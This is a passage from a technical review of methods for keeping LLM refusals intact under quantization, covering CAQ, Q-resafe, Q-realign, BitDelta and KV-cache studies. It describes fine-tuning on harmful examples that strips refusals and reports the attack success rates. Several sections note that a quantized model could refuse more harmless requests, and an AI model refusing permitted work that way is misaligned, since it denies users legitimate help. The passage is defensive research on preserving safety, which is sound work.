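Refusals depended on the cache's number format as well as its number of bits, so more bits didn't always preserve them. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with an evenly spaced 8-bit grid, but 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit floating-point formats available in vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

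Xu and colleagues also rounded one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer's cache alone removed 68.8% of refusals. Rounding a single layer's cache removed more than 10% of refusals for 12 of the 32 layers in Mistral 7B and 33 of the 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. Even if all three models refuse with much the same few words, those words depend on quite different parts of the network.

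The position of the first changed token also differed between the models. Qwen2.5-7B's answers differed from the original model's at the first token in every case. A broken model would do that on any prompt, so this is only weak evidence that the opening was what mattered. In Mistral 7B, which still wrote sensibly, the first difference came anywhere from the first token to the thirty-first. Protecting only the first five tokens would not have prevented many of those later differences.

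## A quantization objective built on the changed tokens

Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) applies the few-tokens idea to compression. It adjusts the rounding so that the quantized model stays close to the aligned model and moves away from the base model, and it gives the most weight to the tokens on which those two differ. Wee and colleagues first posted the method in November 2025 as *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* and later retitled the paper, which still uses both names for the method. They report that CAQ preserves safety at W4A4 better than competing methods and needs no safety data. CAQ did score higher on their main safety test, but their experiments provide little evidence that a small set of safety-related tokens is responsible.

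### Steering the rounding error

CAQ keeps the aligned model's weights frozen. Before rounding, it multiplies a layer's weights W by an invertible matrix T and the layer's inputs X by the inverse of T:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

At full precision, T and its inverse cancel, so the output is unchanged. Once the quantizer rounds WT and T⁻¹X separately, T and T⁻¹ no longer cancel exactly, and the remaining error depends on T. Training T can therefore change only the rounding error, not the full-precision model's output.

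In the earlier example, a weight of 0.234 on a grid with steps of 0.1 rounded to 0.2. If T first multiplies the weight by 1.1, it becomes 0.257 and rounds to 0.3, which is worth 0.273 after dividing by 1.1 again. If T multiplies it by 1.3, it becomes 0.304, also rounds to 0.3, and is worth 0.231. The error is −0.034, +0.039 or −0.003, depending on T. (In a real layer, scaling a weight can also change the grid step for its whole group, and the inputs have rounding errors of their own.)

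The transformations come from OSTQuant, a quantization framework introduced in *OstQuant* (2025). Each one combines a rotation with a separate scaling factor for each channel. The rotation spreads extreme values over many channels so that they don't stretch the quantization grid. One rotation applies across the whole network, and each attention head also has its own. After training, the software merges the transformations into the weights, so they don't slow down the finished model.

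These transformations account for most of the improvement in SafetyBench scores over GPTQ alone. On Llama 3.1 8B at W4A4, GPTQ alone scored 36.6%, no better than guessing, while OSTQuant scored 57.5%. CAQ, which uses the same transformations and changes only the loss used to train them, scored 60.1%.

### The two token sets and the loss

OSTQuant trains its transformations to match the full-precision model's next-token distribution, but only over the most probable tokens. *OstQuant* argues that the rest of a large vocabulary has negligible probability and mostly adds noise. It also shows why training the quantized model to predict the calibration text itself is risky. Training a quantized Llama 2 7B this way lowered its WikiText-2 perplexity to 5.38, better than the unquantized model's 5.47, but the quantized model answered only 69.9% of the questions in an easy science test correctly, compared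 with 72.7% under the distribution-matching loss.

CAQ keeps this matching term and adds a second term that refers to the base model. For each piece of calibration text, it compares the next-token distributions of the base, aligned and quantized models over two sets of k vocabulary entries:

- The top set contains the k entries with the highest probabilities in the aligned model.
- The difference set contains the k entries with the largest values of |p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)|.

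Within a set S, it rescales each model's probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p^S(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum running over the entries u in S.

The loss is then

L = KL( p_aligned^top ‖ p_quantized^top ) − α × KL( p_base^diff ‖ p_quantized^diff ),

averaged over the calibration data. Minimising the first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss also falls as the quantized model gets further from the base model, and α sets the strength of this push.

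Wee and colleagues set k to 500 and α to 0.75 and calibrate on 128 samples from WikiText-2. GPTQ then does the final rounding with its usual reconstruction criterion, so the contrastive loss affects the rounding only through the transformations. The whole optimization takes about 26 minutes for Llama 2 7B on one Nvidia A100, compared with about 22 minutes for OSTQuant.

The first position of the invented refusal from earlier shows how the loss works. The last column adds a quantized model, which gives "Sorry" a lower probability than the model did before quantization.

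| Opening | Aligned | Base | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 90% | 5% | 70% |
| "I" | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| "The" | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| "Sure" | 2% | 25% | 13% |

With k = 3, the top set is "Sorry", "I" and "The", and the difference set is "Sorry", "I" and "Sure". After rescaling, the quantized model's divergence is 0.05 in the pull term and 1.10 in the push term, so the loss is 0.05 − 0.75 × 1.10 = −0.78. If the quantized model matched the aligned one exactly, the divergences would be 0 and 2.24 and the loss would be −1.68. In this example, then, returning to the aligned model lowers the loss, as intended.

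Because of the rescaling, the loss depends only on proportions within each set. If every token in both sets lost half its probability to tokens outside them, neither term would change. With 500 tokens in each set, the tokens outside probably have little probability to begin with, but the loss does not directly penalize an increase.

### SafetyBench scores at 4 bits

The main evidence is accuracy on SafetyBench. OSTQuant was the strongest competing published method on every model in the table. Both quantized columns use 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4).

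| Model | Base, 16-bit | Aligned, 16-bit | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, CAQ recovers about half of what OSTQuant lost. The gains on the other three models are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 points. For Llama 2 13B, the plain average over SafetyBench's seven categories is 54.7% with OSTQuant and 55.0% with CAQ.

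The comparison with OSTQuant is clean because OSTQuant's loss is the pull term alone. But on Llama 3.1 8B, Wee and colleagues got a better result than with OSTQuant's usual loss by training the same transformations to match the aligned model over the whole vocabulary, with no reference to the base model. That version scored 58.0%, which leaves a gain of 2.1 points for everything else CAQ adds.

CAQ predicts text slightly worse than OSTQuant on every model. Perplexity rises from 8.29 to 8.41 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 7.28 to 7.56 on Llama 2 7B, from 8.18 to 8.23 on Qwen2 7B and from 7.07 to 7.42 on Mistral 7B. Average accuracy over 11 general tasks rises by 0.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B but falls by 1.1 on Llama 2 7B and 0.6 on Qwen2 7B, so on those two models the general loss is larger than the safety gain. Much of Llama 2's loss comes from a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where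 accuracy drops from 49.6% to 43.2%. That is close to the base model's 42.6%, which is odd because CAQ is meant to push the quantized model away from the base model.

Wee and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to lower predictive certainty rather than lost knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the method pushes the quantized model away from the base model on Wikipedia calibration text, which the base model predicts better than the aligned model does. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model has a perplexity of 6.14 on WikiText-2, against 7.23 for the aligned model, and the base model is also better for the other models tested.

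The paper presents these results as proof that perplexity and safety are decoupled under quantization. But on this benchmark, the rivals' safety scores mostly rise as perplexity falls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the four rivals that use transformations had perplexities of 9.22, 8.81, 8.57 and 8.29, and SafetyBench scores of 51.6%, 54.8%, 54.9% and 57.5%, respectively. Only CAQ breaks the pattern, as it was designed to. Tests of refusals, such as Xu and colleagues' tests of rounded caches, give much stronger evidence against trusting perplexity.

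The lowest scores in the comparison aren't evidence about alignment either. Simple rounding and plain GPTQ both scored between 35% and 39% on every model, about what guessing would give, and their perplexities ranged from 31 into the thousands. This looks more like computation collapse than the catastrophic drop in safety that Wee and colleagues describe.

### What a multiple-choice gain means

Kharinaev and colleagues showed that a model can stop refusing many requests without losing a point on SafetyBench, so CAQ's 2.6-point gain on that test is evidence more of safety knowledge than of refusal. The gain does seem fairly specific to safety, because CAQ scored 62.7% on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, almost the same as OSTQuant's 62.8%.

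How researchers prompt a model can affect its score more than how they quantize it. Zhang and colleagues, who built SafetyBench, measured 58.8% for the unquantized Llama 2 7B Chat without worked examples and 65.2% with five. Wee and colleagues measured 50.0% for the same model. The gap between the first two scores and the gap between the two teams' results are each several times CAQ's gain on that model.

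The paper says that the gains are most pronounced in Offensiveness and Illegal Activities, which it describes as direct targets of safety training. The category scores don't support this. The table shows CAQ's score minus OSTQuant's, in percentage points.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +1.2 | +7.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Unfairness and bias | +0.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
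| Physical health | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Mental health | +3.2 | +2.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Illegal activities | +2.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Ethics and morality | +2.9 | −3.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Privacy and property | +8.4 | +0.1 | +1.9 | −2.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B gains most in privacy and property, and no category improves by more than a point on all four models. Scores for illegal activities, the category closest to the requests a model ought to refuse, improve on two models and worsen on two.

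The strangest result is for Llama 2 7B, where CAQ's average would be slightly below OSTQuant's without the offensiveness category. The unquantized aligned model scored 48.2% on those questions, a little worse than guessing (49.5%), and CAQ scored 58.6%. A method that preserves alignment shouldn't beat the aligned model by 10 points. The category also seems very sensitive to test format, since Llama 2 7B Chat went from 48.9% to 67.5% when Zhang and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt. CAQ may simply have changed how the model handles the answer letters.

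Wee and colleagues report only one test with harmful requests, on Qwen2 7B. They plot each method's attack success rate on AdvBench against its SafetyBench score and report that CAQ did best on both. They show this in a chart without giving figures in the text, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. It is still the most relevant result in the paper because it measures how the model responds to harmful requests. However, Qwen2 7B had the smallest SafetyBench gain, and there is no matching test for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest. The reported tests also don't measure needless refusals, so a quantized model that had become more reluctant in general would look safer.

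### Whether the rivals reverted to the base model

CAQ pushes the quantized model away from the base model because Wee and colleagues believe that quantized models revert to it. The category scores allow a rough check of this. In most categories the base model scores lower than the aligned one, so reversion and general damage would both lower the score. Where the base model scores higher, reversion should raise the score and general damage should lower it.

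On Offensiveness, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the aligned one, 69.4% against 56.8%. If quantization were moving the aligned model back toward the base model, the quantized versions should have scored above 56.8%. DuQuant, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, the four competing methods that use transformations, all scored lower, between 50.0% and 55.8%. On MMLU, every quantized version in the paper's comparison of losses scored 62 to 63%, below both the aligned model's 68.3% and the base model's 63.9%. Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B each have one category in which the base model does better than the aligned one, and in both cases OSTQuant scored lower than the aligned model.

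General damage explains these results more easily than reversion to the base model does. The check is crude, because damage moves every score towards chance and could hide a small movement towards the base model. Multiple-choice scores might also behave differently from refusals. But if noise caused most of the losses under the competing methods, those methods may not have had the problem that pushing away from the base model is meant to fix, and any benefit from the push must have another cause.

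### How many tokens the method needs

If alignment changed only a few tokens at each position, a small difference set should capture most of the benefit. Wee and colleagues varied the size of this set on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Size of the difference set | SafetyBench | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no push) | 57.5% | 8.29 |
| 5 | 57.0% | 8.31 |
| 10 | 58.4% | 8.34 |
| 50 | 57.4% | 8.36 |
| 100 | 59.1% | 8.39 |
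| 500 | 60.1% | 8.41 |
| 1,000 | 59.7% | 8.43 |

Safety does not improve consistently with the size of the set, although they describe it that way. It goes down, up and down again before improving at 100, while perplexity rises at every step. Safety averages 57.6% across the three smallest sets, which is no better than with no push at all. If the few-tokens claim were right, we would expect instead a large gain from the first handful of tokens and little from the rest.

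Five hundred entries are a tiny part of a vocabulary of 128,000, as Wee and colleagues stress, but that doesn't show that alignment is sparse. A language model usually concentrates its probability on a small number of tokens. A token's probability also can't change by more than the larger of its two probabilities, so the difference set consists mainly of tokens that are likely under at least one of the models. Five hundred of them will often include nearly every plausible next token, so the method compares almost the entire useful part of the distribution.

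Noise makes the pattern harder to read. The paper reports one score per setting, with no error bars or repeated runs. If exactly one of two equally good quantized models were right on 10% of SafetyBench's 11,435 questions, their scores would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance. The jumps between 57.0%, 58.4% and 57.4% are larger, which suggests that the optimization itself gives somewhat different results from run to run. *OstQuant* similarly varies the size of its own top set on Llama 2 7B, with weights, activations and the key-value cache all at 4 bits. Average accuracy on nine tasks stayed between 62.1% and 63.2% as the set grew from 5 to 10,000 tokens, with no clear trend.

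Wee and colleagues also chose the best settings by their SafetyBench scores on Llama 3.1 8B, so the headline 60.1% is the highest of several attempts on the same test. Choosing the best of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the gain. The other models are a fairer test of those settings, and their gains are all below one point. I would expect a gain of that size on a new model and wouldn't count on 2.6 points.

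### What the difference set adds

Another set of runs on Llama 3.1 8B compared three ways of choosing tokens. The first uses the whole vocabulary in both the pull and push terms. The second uses the aligned model's most likely tokens for the pull and the base model's most likely tokens for the push. The third, CAQ, uses its difference set. Each cell gives the SafetyBench score, with perplexity in brackets.

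| α | Whole vocabulary | Likeliest tokens | Difference set (CAQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.4% (8.35) | 58.6% (8.34) | 58.6% (8.28) |
| 0.20 | 58.5% (8.42) | 58.5% (8.45) | 58.7% (8.31) |
| 0.50 | 59.1% (8.86) | 58.7% (8.95) | 58.1% (8.40) |
| 0.75 | 59.7% (10.68) | 60.5% (10.79) | 60.1% (8.41) |
| 1.00 | 55.7% (69,031) | 55.2% (210,176) | 59.0% (8.43) |

All five CAQ settings scored above the 57.5% achieved with the pull term alone, averaging 58.9%. This is reasonable evidence that pushing away from the base model helps this model a little. It doesn't show that the choice of tokens matters for safety, because at an α of 0.75 the variant with no difference set scored 60.5%, slightly more than CAQ.

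The difference set clearly matters for stability. At the same α, perplexity was 10.79 for that variant and 8.41 for CAQ. An engineer would be right to prefer CAQ because it better preserves the model's language ability, but not because it adds any safety.

The set may achieve this partly by weakening the push. CAQ's perplexity hardly changes with α, and at an α of 1 it is about the same as the other variants' at 0.2. Among runs with perplexities between 8.40 and 8.45, the other two variants both scored 58.5%, while CAQ's three runs scored 58.1%, 60.1% and 59.0%. CAQ's average is about half a point higher, a difference that a single lucky run could produce.

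### A loss that rewards overshooting

The paper's appendix argues that the method has the right target. It considers the loss over the whole vocabulary with α equal to 1,

L = KL( p_aligned ‖ p_quantized ) − KL( p_base ‖ p_quantized ),

and states that L is lowest when the quantized model equals the aligned one. This is wrong, as an example with two tokens shows. Let the aligned model give "Sorry" and "Sure" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let the base model give them 0.2 and 0.8.

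| Quantized model | Divergence from aligned | Divergence from base | Loss, α = 1 | Loss, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 (equals aligned) | 0 | 1.36 | −1.36 | −1.02 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.14 | 3.19 | −3.04 | −2.24 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.37 | 5.03 | −4.66 | −3.40 |

The loss keeps falling as the quantized model becomes more extreme than the aligned model. The appendix relies on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. This gives the first term a lower bound, but the second term is subtracted and can grow without limit.

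The appendix's own expansion of the loss makes the problem visible. With α included, and leaving out terms that don't depend on the quantized model, it reads

L = −Σ ( p_aligned(v) − α × p_base(v) ) × log p_quantized(v).

If a token's bracket is negative, the loss falls without limit as the quantized model's probability for that token approaches zero. When α is 0.75, this applies to every token whose probability under the aligned model is less than three quarters of its probability under the base model. When α is 1, it applies to at least one token wherever the two models' distributions differ, because each distribution sums to 1 and the aligned model can't raise one token's probability without lowering another's.

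If every bracket is positive, the loss does have a minimum, at

p_quantized(v) = ( p_aligned(v) − α × p_base(v) ) / (1 − α).

Even this lies beyond the aligned model. In the example, an α of 0.1 puts the minimum at 97.8% for "Sorry" instead of 90%.

We can also look at the signal that training sends to each logit. Its slope is

(1 − α) × p_quantized(v) − ( p_aligned(v) − α × p_base(v) ).

The first part normally stops training, because it grows as the quantized model gives the token more probability. At an α of 0.75, it has a quarter of its usual strength. At an α of 1, it is zero, so the training signal stays the same no matter how far the model has already moved.

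This fits the jump in perplexity at an α of 1 very well. A model that gave all 128,000 vocabulary entries equal probability would have a perplexity of 128,000. This model's perplexity was 210,176, which is only possible if it assigned tiny probabilities to words that do occur. Yet it scored 55.2% on SafetyBench, far above guessing, whereas simple rounding scored 37.5% with a perplexity of only 118. Overshooting would explain both results, because it can make a model's probabilities far too extreme and still leave the right answer letter ahead of the wrong ones.

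Wee and colleagues attribute the explosion to the long tail of improbable tokens, whose small gradients add noise over a whole vocabulary. That noise may contribute, but the variant that used only the 500 most likely tokens exploded even more. Those 500 include many improbable tokens but leave out almost all of the tail. The explosion also qualifies a claim in *OstQuant* that transformations which cancel at full precision effectively prevent overfitting. The weights stayed frozen in these runs, so the transformations ruined the model's predictions through rounding error alone.

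The incentive to overshoot remains with the difference set, because the set includes by design the tokens whose probability fell most, and for those the loss often has no lower bound. In the earlier example with four openings, CAQ's exact loss was −1.68 when the quantized model matched the aligned one, but it drops to −3.20 if "Sorry" rises to 99% and the other three shrink to a tenth of their share. CAQ's perplexity still stayed at 8.43 with an α of 1, so something restrained it in practice, though the mathematical appendix gives no reason for this.

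Overshooting does not necessarily make a model less safe. When Bach and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the difference between an aligned model and its base model, harmful completions almost disappeared. A wider gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" would also make rounding errors less likely to change which one the model picks. But CAQ would then change the aligned model's behaviour, not just preserve it, and could make the model refuse more harmless requests.

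### Refusals and encyclopaedia text

CAQ selects its tokens on passages from Wikipedia, so the difference set must consist of changes from alignment training other than the openings of refusals. Suppose a passage begins "The river rises in the". The base model might favour "Carpathians" and the aligned model "mountains", perhaps because chat training taught it to prefer plainer words. Both tokens would enter the set, and the loss would push the quantized model further towards "mountains". On Wikipedia text, the set therefore includes places where the two models differ for any reason, although Wee and colleagues describe it as isolating the places where safety alignment has changed the model.

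CAQ also improved Mistral 7B's score by 0.7 points, about as much as it improved Llama 2 7B Chat's, although Wee and colleagues say Mistral 7B's developers released it without explicit safety training. They attribute the gain to CAQ preserving implicit safety features, but it could equally come from preserving instruction tuning in general.

CAQ might still protect refusals indirectly, much as Bach and Tran's penalty on a single word protected more than that word. The same transformations apply to every input, so preserving the aligned model's general behavior on Wikipedia text could also preserve the computations it uses to refuse. The AdvBench result for Qwen2 7B is compatible with this. But if CAQ works this way, it is because alignment's effects are broad and depend on shared computations, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that safety is confined to a few token choices.

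Some experiments that need fairly little compute could separate these explanations. One would replace the difference set with 500 tokens drawn at random from those to which either model assigns high probability, and keep everything else the same. If the scores didn't change, they would not depend on the differences between the models. Another would calibrate on harmful requests paired with the aligned model's refusals, and compare the results with those from Wikipedia text. The difference set would then contain the opening words that determine whether a model refuses. Both experiments would need several runs per setting and a count of refusals on harmful and harmless requests.

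## Protecting alignment through weights, activations or later repair

CAQ uses a model's output probabilities to decide what quantization should preserve. Other methods identify the weights or hidden states that refusals depend on, or repair the model after quantization. Most of these methods don't need the base model, but many need harmful requests, which CAQ does not need.

### Finding the weights that matter

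In 2024, Wei and colleagues argued that a small share of a model's weights is responsible for its safety behaviour. If so, an engineer could keep those weights at high precision and round the rest. The evidence about token choices doesn't show whether this claim is true.

*Q-resafe* ranks weights with SNIP, a score that researchers first used for pruning. For a weight w and a loss L, here the negative log-probability of an answer, the score is

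score(w) = | w × ∂L/∂w |,

averaged over a calibration set. It estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. By default, Q-resafe treats the top 60% of weights as safety-critical, which is hardly a small share.

Rounding a weight is also different from removing it, so SNIP can rank weights in the wrong order for a quantizer. On a grid with a step of 0.1, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05, and the loss changes by roughly the gradient times that error. A weight near 1.0 with a gradient of 0.01 has a SNIP score of 0.01, but rounding it changes the loss by at most 0.0005. A weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 0.005, yet rounding it can change the loss by 0.005, ten times as much.

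Evidence from quantized models is suggestive at best. Kadadekar found that neurons a probe had linked to safety had more quantization error overall, but says this doesn't establish a causal mechanism.

### Patching a model after quantization

Q-resafe gives the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one. It labels the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected, so nobody has to write refusals or label answers. It then trains the quantized model on these pairs with DPO. The training uses LoRA matrices, updates only the parts that correspond to safety-critical weights, and rounds the result to the quantized model's format.

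The patch may still change weights outside the chosen set. The algorithm freezes parts of the two LoRA matrices, but the update is their product, and each entry of the first matrix affects a whole row of that product.

The researchers varied the share of weights they updated in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat during one pass over harmless conversations. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation from 1 to 10.

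| Weights updated | Attack success rate | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |

The 42.2% in the last row is for a model with no patch, so it shows that patching helps. *Q-resafe* presents it as proof that identifying critical weights matters, but showing that would take a comparison with randomly chosen weights, which the paper's ablation lacks. Updating the top 20% of weights removed about 70% of the successful attacks, and a random 20% might have done the same. Updating every weight gave the best safety and conversation results, so the clearest benefit of selection is speed. In another test, ordinary DPO reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% in 9.6 GPU hours, while Q-resafe reduced it to 1.6% in 1.2 GPU hours.

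Some of the paper's figures exaggerate the damage that Q-resafe has to repair. The paper compares an attack success rate of 42.4% for 4-bit AWQ with 0.3% for the original model, but the 42.4% comes from a test with altered sampling settings. The original model scored 25.1% under the same settings, so rounding added about 17 points rather than the 42 implied by the paper's comparison.

Other figures reflect both rounding and fine-tuning. A 4-bit model made with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model through LoRA, had an attack success rate of 85.3% after training on ten harmful examples. The 16-bit model reached 50.0% after training on the same number, so much of the damage came from the examples. Q-resafe kept the rate to 13.5%, well below both.

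With harmless training data, Q-resafe's attack success rate was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, compared with 29.5% and 38.6% for AWQ. The paper doesn't report results for W4A4.

### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

A training-free version of Q-resafe keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4 bits. Across six sampling settings, attack success rates were 18.2 to 29.8% for the original Llama 2, 30.3 to 42.4% with AWQ and 18.4 to 30.6% with the protected weights. The method preserves the original model's safety almost completely, but it uses a lot of memory. If 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. A model with 70 billion weights would then need about 98 GB, compared with 35 GB if every weight were stored at 4 bits, plus a record of which weights are kept at 16 bits.

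Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, do much the same with a different score:

SafeScore(w) = I_safe(w) − β × I_general(w).

Each I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. The first term uses 128 harmful requests, and the second uses 128 ordinary instructions. The method also adds a similar score for fairness. The squared gradient doesn't depend on the weight's size, so in the example above it would correctly rank the smaller weight first.

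They compared their score with SNIP on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives attack success rates on Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, two sets of requests that a model should refuse.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, their score | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, their score | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |

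Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that their score works better, especially for fairness. For safety, each score does better on one of the two benchmarks. These results also can't show which score prevents more damage, because plain AWQ did no damage even with no protected weights. Its results were 6.0% and 9.0%, compared with 6.1% and 9.7% for the unquantized model.

Their results in other languages are harder to explain. On harmful requests in Korean, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies 15.2% of the time, the AWQ version 9.6% and the protected version 66.1%. In Arabic, the figures were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. Preserving the original weights can't by itself make a model so much safer than the original. One possible reason is that SafeScore subtracts a weight's importance for general tasks, so many of the weights that get rounded are ones that ordinary abilities depend on. Damage to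 those weights could make the model more reluctant to answer any request. Testing it on harmless Korean and Arabic requests would show whether it refuses those more often too.

### Protecting layers of the key-value cache

Xu and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and protect parts of the key-value cache. They explain why some models need a finer grid and others need full precision by how widely each channel (a dimension of the cached keys and values) varies.

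Suppose one channel spans a range of 100 and another a range of 5. If both share a 4-bit grid, its steps are 100/15, or about 6.7, wide, so the second channel loses nearly all its detail. Giving each channel its own scale should preserve refusals if they depend on the narrow channel, but will hardly help if they depend on the wide one, because its range already determines the step size.

The test is a ratio called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR):

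PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

If a model loses 40% of its refusals with a shared scale and 8% with separate scales, PCR is 80%. An engineer first rounds one layer's cache at a time and tests at least 50 prompts to find the layer where refusals fall most. The engineer then calculates PCR for that layer from 20 prompts. If PCR is above 70%, the method gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. If it is below 30%, the method keeps the critical layers' caches at 16 bits. Between 30% and 70%, it does both.

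Xu and colleagues report that PCR correctly indicated which kind of treatment to use for all ten models they checked. The treatments recovered up to 97% of lost refusals and typically used 0 to 7% more memory. The paper is less consistent about models with a high PCR and many sensitive layers. Its rules prescribe both treatments for them, but it lists finer scales alone as effective for two such models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

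The method is most useful when one layer causes most of the damage, as in Qwen2.5-7B. In Yi-1.5-9B, most layers are sensitive, so protecting one would leave most of the problem unsolved. These findings concern cached activations, so they don't refute Wei and colleagues' claim about weights, but they show that the parts worth protecting can be spread across many layers.

### Separating harmful requests from harmless ones

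In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning brought the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests closer together, and they choose the quantizer's settings to push those states apart again.

They first trained a linear classifier for each layer of the original aligned model, using 500 harmless and 500 harmful examples. A classifier with weights w and offset b gives a hidden state h the score w · h + b, and a positive score classifies the state as harmful. Every classifier was more than 90% accurate. Some of that accuracy may reflect differences in topic or style, because the harmless and harmful examples came from different datasets.

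Next, they quantize the fine-tuned model one block at a time, using 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. For each request, the loss is

(1 − y) × ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y × λ × log(1 + exp(−(w · ĥ + b))).

Here y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, W is the block's weight matrix, hats mark quantized values, and λ weights the second term. The first term applies only to harmless requests and keeps the block's output close to the fine-tuned model's. The second applies only to harmful requests, and before multiplying by λ, its value is 2.13 at a classifier score of −2, 0.69 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. The push toward higher scores therefore fades once a request is well inside the harmful side, whereas CAQ's loss can keep falling as the quantized model moves further from the base model.

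The quantizer can adjust only how it scales the channels and where it clips large weights. Rounding errors are small at 8 bits, so much of the repair probably comes from clipping, which can change the largest weights much more than rounding does.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions of which 10% were harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 44.2% of harmful test requests. Q-realign cut that share to 8.7% at W8A8 (8-bit weights and activations), while accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The share of harmful answers fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The whole process took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card.

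The method worked less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W4A16), the harmful rate for Llama 2 was 13.6% and accuracy was 45.4%. With 4-bit activations as well (W4A4), the harmful rate was 2.9%, but accuracy was 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues say the answers had become less coherent, and suggest a stronger quantizer might solve this.

These results show that a quantizer can restore refusals, but not that Q-realign prevents the loss that quantization itself causes. The main tests also measured harmful answers and task accuracy, but not how often the model refused harmless requests that sound alarming. These refusals would be natural to test because Q-realign pushes apart everything its classifiers consider harmful, which could include such requests.

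### Storing the weight delta separately

DAQ tries to preserve the weight delta while rounding the combined weights. BitDelta, an earlier method, avoids combining them. It keeps the starting model at full precision and stores one bit per weight for whether fine-tuning raised or lowered that weight:

Ŵ = W_start + γ × sign(W_tuned − W_start).

The scale γ begins as the average size of the changes. A short calibration then adjusts it so that the compressed model's logits stay close to the fine-tuned model's.

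Suppose fine-tuning changed four weights by 0.001, −0.003, 0.002 and −0.002. The average size of these changes is 0.002, so BitDelta starts with changes of 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. If the full weights were rounded to a 4-bit grid with a step of 0.1, each change would be at most 3% of a step and would usually disappear. Storing the changes separately prevents this, because their grid is scaled to the changes rather than to the much larger weights.

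This saves no memory for a single model, because the starting weights take 16 bits each and the delta adds one more. It saves memory when serving many fine-tuned versions of the same model, since ten versions need 26 bits per weight instead of 160. An engineer could also round the starting weights to 4 bits, which would bring a single model to 5 bits per weight. The stored changes would survive, but rounding errors in the starting weights could still flip token choices.

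A change that survives rounding may still lose its effect. In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned aligned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then used BitDelta to compress the resulting change to one bit per weight. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers from 1.10 to 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, and compression brought it back down to 1.13. The same fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 48.2% to 56.0%, and compression kept more than half of that gain, leaving accuracy at 53.0%.

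Liu and colleagues call this a free lunch, because the starting model was safe and the change was harmful. When the starting model is an unaligned base model, the delta contains the safety training, so losing its effect would be a serious problem. Their results don't show how much of that training would survive compression. The amount may also vary between models, since Mistral 7B's attack success rate only fell from 93% to 69% after compression.

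They also compressed the whole fine-tuned model with GPTQ and with 8-bit rounding. Harmfulness for Llama 2 stayed at 3.34 and 3.35. If rounding generally pulled a model back to its starting point, it should have restored some refusals, so this result counts against such a tendency. Larger rounding errors might have a different effect.

### Training refusals to tolerate errors

Another approach is to make refusals less sensitive to weight errors before quantization. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an aligned model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to change the weights without calculating gradients through the network.

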